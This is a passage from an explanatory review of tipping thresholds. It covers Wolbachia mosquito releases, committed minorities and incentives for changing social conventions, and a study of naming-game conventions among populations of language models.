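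No field trial has located the threshold as the yeast experiment did, by starting similar populations just above and just below it. The estimates for wMel agree closely enough to plan releases that start well above the threshold, but not to predict whether wMel will spread or die out in a population that starts with 25% of mosquitoes infected.

### Heat

High temperatures can weaken the infection after it is established. In field tests reported in *Loss of cytoplasmic incompatibility in Wolbachia-infected Aedes aegypti under field conditions*, heat made infected males less able to block the reproduction of uninfected females. If these males prevented 50% of the females' eggs from hatching instead of 100%, an infection that reduces fitness by 20% would have a threshold of 40% instead of 20%. Heat also made infected females partly incompatible with infected males, which would raise the threshold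 further.

Ross, Axford and colleagues (2020), in *Heatwaves cause fluctuations in wMel Wolbachia densities and frequencies in Aedes aegypti*, found that the infected share of larvae in Cairns fell to 83% in the month after a heatwave that reached 43.6°C. *Environmental factors influence the local establishment of Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes* reports that the infected share in two communities in central Vietnam fell repeatedly in the hot dry season and recovered in cooler months. This would be expected if heat pushes a population towards the threshold but not below it.

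### Releases across whole cities

Programmes now cover whole cities with many releases instead of waiting for the infection to spread. *Scaled deployment of Wolbachia to protect the community from dengue* describes how wMel became established across 66 km² of Townsville, Australia, in 28 months. *Long-Term Durability and Public Health Impact of City-Wide wMel Wolbachia Mosquito Releases* reports that in the last part of Niterói, Brazil, to receive mosquitoes, the infected share rose from 51% to 92% in the months after releases ended. The 92% figure comes from only 24 larvae, but a rise without further releases suggests that the population had crossed its threshold.

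The World Mosquito Program leads many of these releases and has worked in eleven countries. Not every release has succeeded. *Improving Wolbachia-based control programs in urban settings* notes that wMel did not fully establish itself in Medellín, Colombia.

A randomised trial of Wolbachia releases in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, found 77% fewer dengue cases in treated areas, according to *Proceedings of the 7th Asia Dengue Summit, June 2024*. *Results From Brazilian Trial Build Strong Case for Widespread Deployment* (Davis, 2026) covers a trial with almost 6,000 schoolchildren in Belo Horizonte, Brazil. The results, released in November 2026, showed that Wolbachia was 68.5% effective against dengue and 73.3% effective against chikungunya, another virus that these mosquitoes carry. One of the trial's leaders said the results could help the method gain prequalification from the World Health Organization,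 a quality approval that would help it spread worldwide.

CNA's *Releasing mosquitoes to fight dengue* (2026) describes a Wolbachia programme in Singapore that releases only infected males, whose matings with uninfected wild females produce no offspring. It aims to shrink the mosquito population rather than replace it with an infected one. Males don't pass the bacterium on, so there is no threshold above which the infection sustains itself, and the releases have to continue.

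## Social conventions: committed minorities and temporary incentives

A mosquito programme can breed and release as many infected mosquitoes as it needs. People who want to replace a social convention have to work with the population they have. Suppose everyone in a town carries shells, although silver would pay better. With the payoffs used for the trading towns, silver earns more than shells once over 40% of traders carry it. There are three ways to get there:

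- Campaigners can persuade more than 40% of traders to switch on the same day. Nobody has to stay loyal after that, because silver already pays better.
- They can recruit a smaller group who carry silver every day, whatever it costs them.
- A government can pay silver carriers a bonus until enough traders have switched.

### How committed people move the threshold

Let z be the share of the whole town that always carries silver. These people count towards the 40%, so the share of the other traders who must carry silver falls to (0.4 − z)/(1 − z). With 20% committed, a quarter of the others is enough. With more than 40% committed, carrying silver is better for the other traders even if none of them do so. Carrying shells is then no longer an equilibrium for them, and the town moves to silver from any start.

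This assumes that traders copy only those who earn more. If they sometimes copy people who earn less, a smaller group is enough. Suppose a trader who compares earnings with someone else copies that person with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β × gain)), where β measures how strongly people respond to payoffs. Let s be the total share of silver carriers. Shells then pay 2 − 5s more than silver, and the flows of traders in the two directions balance when

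z = s × (1 − e^(−β(2 − 5s))).

The right side is zero at s = 0 and s = 0.4, and at β = 1 it peaks at 13% in between. If 10% of the town is committed, the flows balance at two shares. The lower share, 14%, is a stable equilibrium in which the committed group and a few converts carry silver. The higher share, 33%, is the new threshold. If 14% of the town is committed, the flows don't balance at any share below 40%, and the town moves to all silver, because the old equilibrium and the threshold have merged and disappeared in a saddle-node bifurcation.

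| How strongly traders respond to payoffs | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| β = 1 | 13% |
| β = 5 | 28% |
| β = 10 | 32% |
| They never copy anyone who earns less | 40% |

The committed group can disband once more than 40% of traders would carry silver without it.

Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, studied this copying rule in a stag hunt with a threshold of one half. They express critical mass as the number of committed players per ordinary player. Converted to shares of the whole population, their critical values are about 29% at β = 10 and 7% at β = 1. They report no critical mass at β = 100, but their equation gives one of about 45%.

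In the Hawk-Dove game, committed cooperators made the other players less cooperative if those players responded strongly to payoffs. Each additional cooperator is another person to exploit, so there is no tipping point.

Committed people on both sides can remove path dependence. *Breaking coexistence* (2025) gives the threshold for a game where the payoff is α for matching and 1 − α for failing to match, and the committed people are evenly split between the two conventions. If they make up more than 1 − 1/(2α) of the population, the population ends up evenly split whatever its initial mix. When the payoff for matching is three times the payoff for failing to match, the threshold is one third.

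### A quarter of the group

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied committed minorities with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face, which both had to name. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Nobody knew how large their group was.

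Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then introduced confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, confederates made up at most 21% of the population, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the other five, confederates made up 25–31%, and between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, the minority succeeded only in the group with one extra confederate.

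These results seem to contradict the threshold formula because the participants saw only their own partners' choices, not the true shares. Both names give the same reward if everyone uses them, so the threshold is 50%, and people who knew the true shares would ignore a minority of 25%. Centola and colleagues assume that each person remembers the last 12 meetings and uses the name that was more common in them. This rule predicted 80% of participants' choices.

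With 25% confederates, about 3% of the others happen to meet the new name often enough to switch. That raises its share to 28%, so more people meet it often enough, and the process continues until everyone has switched. With 20% confederates, the new name's share stalls at about 21%.

To find the critical share, let F(s) be the chance that the new name is the more common one in 12 random meetings when a share s of the population uses it, counting half of the ties. The population is at rest when

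s = z + (1 − z)F(s).

This has a solution below one half only if z is at most 24.2%. Centola and colleagues got 24.3% from simulations of large populations. The same calculation for other memory lengths gives:

| Meetings remembered | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 17% |
| 12 | 24% |
| 100 | 39% |
| Unlimited | 50% |

Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal value. Their experiment is good evidence that a tipping point exists, but ten groups are too few to locate it precisely, and under their model it could be anywhere from 20% to 30% in an experiment this short.

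### Groups that keep a harmful norm

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied when a group abandons a norm that has become bad for it. They used no confederates. Their 1,020 participants formed 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each period, participants were randomly paired and each chose blue or green. Everyone earned more from blue at first, so blue became the norm. Individual preferences then shifted to green at random times, until everyone would have earned more if the whole group had switched.

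People who failed to match their partner paid a penalty, which was larger when more of the group had chosen the other colour. Let b be the extra payoff from green and p the maximum penalty. If a share q of the group chooses green, the expected penalty is p(1 − 2q) higher for green than for blue. Green therefore pays better once q exceeds

½ − b/(2p).

With a threshold of 43%, none of the six groups changed. When a larger benefit from green lowered the threshold to 30%, all six changed, and when a smaller penalty lowered it to 23%, five of six did. In another condition, the participants set the penalty themselves. They could have made change easy, but they raised the penalty over time, which kept the threshold at 40% on average, and only one group in six changed. People were particularly likely to raise the penalty after losing a lot by failing to match.

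Andreoni and colleagues also tried to help groups across the 43% threshold without changing b or p:

| Intervention | Groups that changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 6 |
| A poll on which colour people preferred | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about typical preferences | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 3 of 6 |
| A reward for those who chose the winning colour longest | 3 of 6 |
| Instant feedback on everyone's choices | 1 of 6 |

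The poll's effect is the most interesting result because the poll changed neither the payoffs nor the current mix of choices. In a model where the state is only the strategy mix, a poll would do nothing. But the people in these groups also had expectations, and changing many people's expectations at once worked better than rewarding pioneers. Instant feedback probably did so little because it quickly showed pioneers that almost nobody had followed them.

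Pioneers tended to be more tolerant of risk and less conformist. Even in groups that changed, most of them would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout.

### Conventions among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar naming game with large language models. Each population consisted of copies of one model, usually 24. In each interaction, two randomly paired copies each chose a letter as a name. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. A copy's prompt listed its last five interactions but did not mention a wider population.

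Populations of all four models settled on a shared name, and those of three models did so within about 15 rounds. The choice of name was often far from random. When the options were Q and M, copies of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. Yet all 40 populations of this model ended up using M.

The bias came from how the copies responded to their history. A copy that had failed to match first with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, but one that had failed first with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time. Such differences were enough to tip the whole population, although tests of single copies with no history would not reveal them.

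Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement on one letter and added copies that always used the other. They looked for the smallest number that would overturn the convention:

| Model | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
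| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama-3.1 populations abandoned Q on their own, so agreement on Q was not a stable equilibrium for them. Ashery and colleagues attribute the other differences to the size and depth of the basins. M has the larger basin in most of these populations, so moving them off M takes more committed copies.

The exact numbers are less reliable than the spread. Each number comes from ten runs, except Llama-3's, which comes from only three. The Llama-3 copies also remembered three interactions instead of five. For the other models, a minority counted as large enough only if it succeeded within 30 rounds, so a smaller one might have succeeded with more time. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones could behave quite differently.

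### Why there is no universal critical share

No single number describes the committed share needed to change a convention, because it depends on the payoffs. In the stag hunt, raising the value of a hare can move the threshold anywhere between 0% and 100%, and that share moves with it. Memory and the way people copy each other can also cut the share to a fraction of the threshold, as they did in the naming game.

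A minority's effect also depends on what its members do. *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* studies anticonformists, people who always oppose whatever is popular. A population needs only about half as many of them as of people who ignore social pressure to get similar benefits, because anticonformists lead a change instead of waiting until they prefer it themselves.

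Some campaigns try to make people less afraid of coordination failure without asking them to commit to anything. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) calculates how many people such a campaign must influence for the better convention to win in the very long run, when rare mistakes keep moving the population. If everyone else switches only above a threshold τ, the share of people influenced must exceed 2τ − 1, however strong the influence. For the stag hunters, whose threshold is 75%, the campaign must influence more than half the population. But as with other long-run predictions, a large population could take far too long to reach the predicted outcome.

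### Paying people to switch for a while

A temporary incentive works if the population is inside the desired basin when the payments stop. Suppose 10% of the shell town carries silver, and the government pays silver carriers a bonus of 2 per meeting. Under the replicator equation, their share passes 40% after about 1.9 units of time, and the bonuses cost a total of 0.72 per trader in the town. With a bonus of 3, the same shift takes 0.9 units and costs 0.55. The larger bonus is cheaper here because it ends sooner, but the total can't fall below about 0.41, however large the bonus.

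The answer changes if the cost of a bonus rises faster than its size. *Node-Wise Dynamic Optimal Control for Evolutionary Games on General Multilayer Networks* (2026) solves the problem for a prisoner's dilemma where the cost per unit of time rises with the square of the bonus u. If the desired behaviour pays D less than the alternative, the speed of progress is proportional to u − D. The cost per unit of progress is therefore proportional to u²/(u − D), so the cheapest bonus is always twice the current payoff gap (u = 2D).

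The same reasoning applies to the shell town. The bonus should be 3 when 10% of traders carry silver and 1 when 30% do. Both the gap and the speed of change approach zero as the share nears 40%, so a real programme would have to pay slightly more than this to push the share past that point.

Rewards and punishments can both close the same gap. In simulations where players could agree in advance to coordinate, *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) found that rewards led to more coordination than punishments at every budget tested. The advantage was especially clear when the budget was small.

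### Whom to pay

Mittal, González-Novo López and colleagues (2025) look for the cheapest one-off payments that lead 90% of a population to adopt a new product (*Targeted incentives for social tipping in heterogeneous networked populations*). They simulate populations of 1,000 people who differ in how much they like the product and how many neighbours they have. Each person wants to match their neighbours. At the start, a planner pays selected people just enough to make them switch. After that, everyone is free to switch back.

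In the main setting, a person who likes both products equally and has ten neighbours using the old one needs a payment of 5 to switch, while a person with 100 such neighbours needs 50. Well-connected people influence more people, but they need larger payments and are more likely to switch back, because so many of their neighbours still use the old product.

When preferences vary widely, paying those who already like the new product most is usually cheapest, because they need less money and are more likely to stick with it. Earlier work had recommended targeting resistant people, since the willing ones may follow anyway. Mittal and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that work's assumption that everyone costs the same to persuade. When they made switching back impossible, targeting well-connected or resistant people became cheapest in more cases.

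Segregation also affects whom to pay. If people mostly know others with similar preferences, paying enthusiasts changes only their own community. Among the strategies based on preferences, paying resistant people is then cheapest if the population leans towards the new product, though adoption takes much longer. If the population leans against the product, choosing people at random is cheapest.

These results assume that the planner knows what each person needs. Mittal and colleagues point out that people could exaggerate how reluctant they are in order to get a larger payment, in which case the planner might have to offer everyone the same amount.

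### A bonus that adjusts itself

A government may not know the payoffs well enough to calculate a bonus or the threshold. Zino, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection in Replicator Equations Using Adaptive-Gain Control*, propose a rule that needs neither. Let x be the share of people who still follow the old convention and g the size of the bonus. The bonus changes according to

dg/dt = φ(x) × g,

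where φ(x) is positive when x is above a chosen level δ and negative when x is below it. A simple choice is φ(x) = p(x − δ), where p sets how fast the bonus adjusts.

The government has to observe x continuously and know a safe value for δ, meaning that the old convention would die out by itself from any share up to δ. A cautious guess is enough. In the shell town, shells die out once their share is below 60%, but suppose the government is sure only about 50%. It pays the bonus to silver carriers who meet shell carriers, so the equations are

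dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5x − 3 − gx) and dg/dt = (x − 0.5)g.

If 10% of traders carry silver at first and the bonus starts at 1, the town develops as follows:

| Time | Silver carriers | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 6% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 19% | 3.5 |
| 3.5 | 40% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 98% | 2.6 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 0.2 |

At first the bonus is too small to offset silver's disadvantage, so silver carriers become rarer. But the bonus keeps growing as long as most people carry shells, so it must eventually outweigh that disadvantage. Once the town has crossed into the basin of all-silver, the bonus fades automatically. Zino and colleagues prove that this happens in every two-strategy coordination game, as long as some people follow the new convention at the start.

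They prove the same for a bonus that people receive when two followers of the new convention meet, but with an extra condition. Such meetings become very rare if the new convention is dying out, so the bonus must grow faster than the convention's followers disappear. To guarantee this, the government needs to know an upper limit on what a person loses by breaking with the old convention when everyone else follows it. In the shell town, that loss is 2.

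In the simulations by Zino and colleagues, the bonus for matching worked faster but reached higher peaks. But they set p to 7 for that bonus and to 1 for the other, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of bonus is better.

The proofs also assume that people respond only to current payoffs. But the bonus grows while people hold out, so traders who understood the rule might wait for a larger one.

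### When the payments can't stop

A temporary incentive can't keep a population in a state that is unstable without it. Zino and colleagues prove that if the target is not a stable equilibrium of the original game, no version of their rule can both bring the population to it from every mixed start and then let the incentive fade to zero.

The example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. In a population of cooperators, a player who switches to defection gains 1, so any payment for mutual cooperation must stay above 1 permanently, or defectors will return. A bonus for cooperators who meet defectors can't sustain full cooperation, however large it is, because cooperators would almost never meet a defector.

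The rule for this case raises the payment for mutual cooperation as long as any defectors remain and never lowers it, so the payment can settle well above what is needed. The government could also maintain a mix of cooperators and defectors. Keeping the population at half cooperators, for example, would require a permanent bonus of 2 for each cooperator who meets a defector.

*The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation* (2026) also includes the government's costs of identifying defectors and compensating for the damage they cause. With the costs it assumes, full cooperation would be infinitely expensive, so a government would have to accept some defection.

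A more drastic reform can avoid permanent payments by removing the old option. *Changing the Game* (2026) compares subsidies with reforms that add, delete or replace choices, and finds that their effect depends mainly on whether the old equilibrium still exists afterwards. Banning shells would leave the town with only silver. If a reform removes an old convention but leaves several alternatives, people still have to coordinate on one of them.
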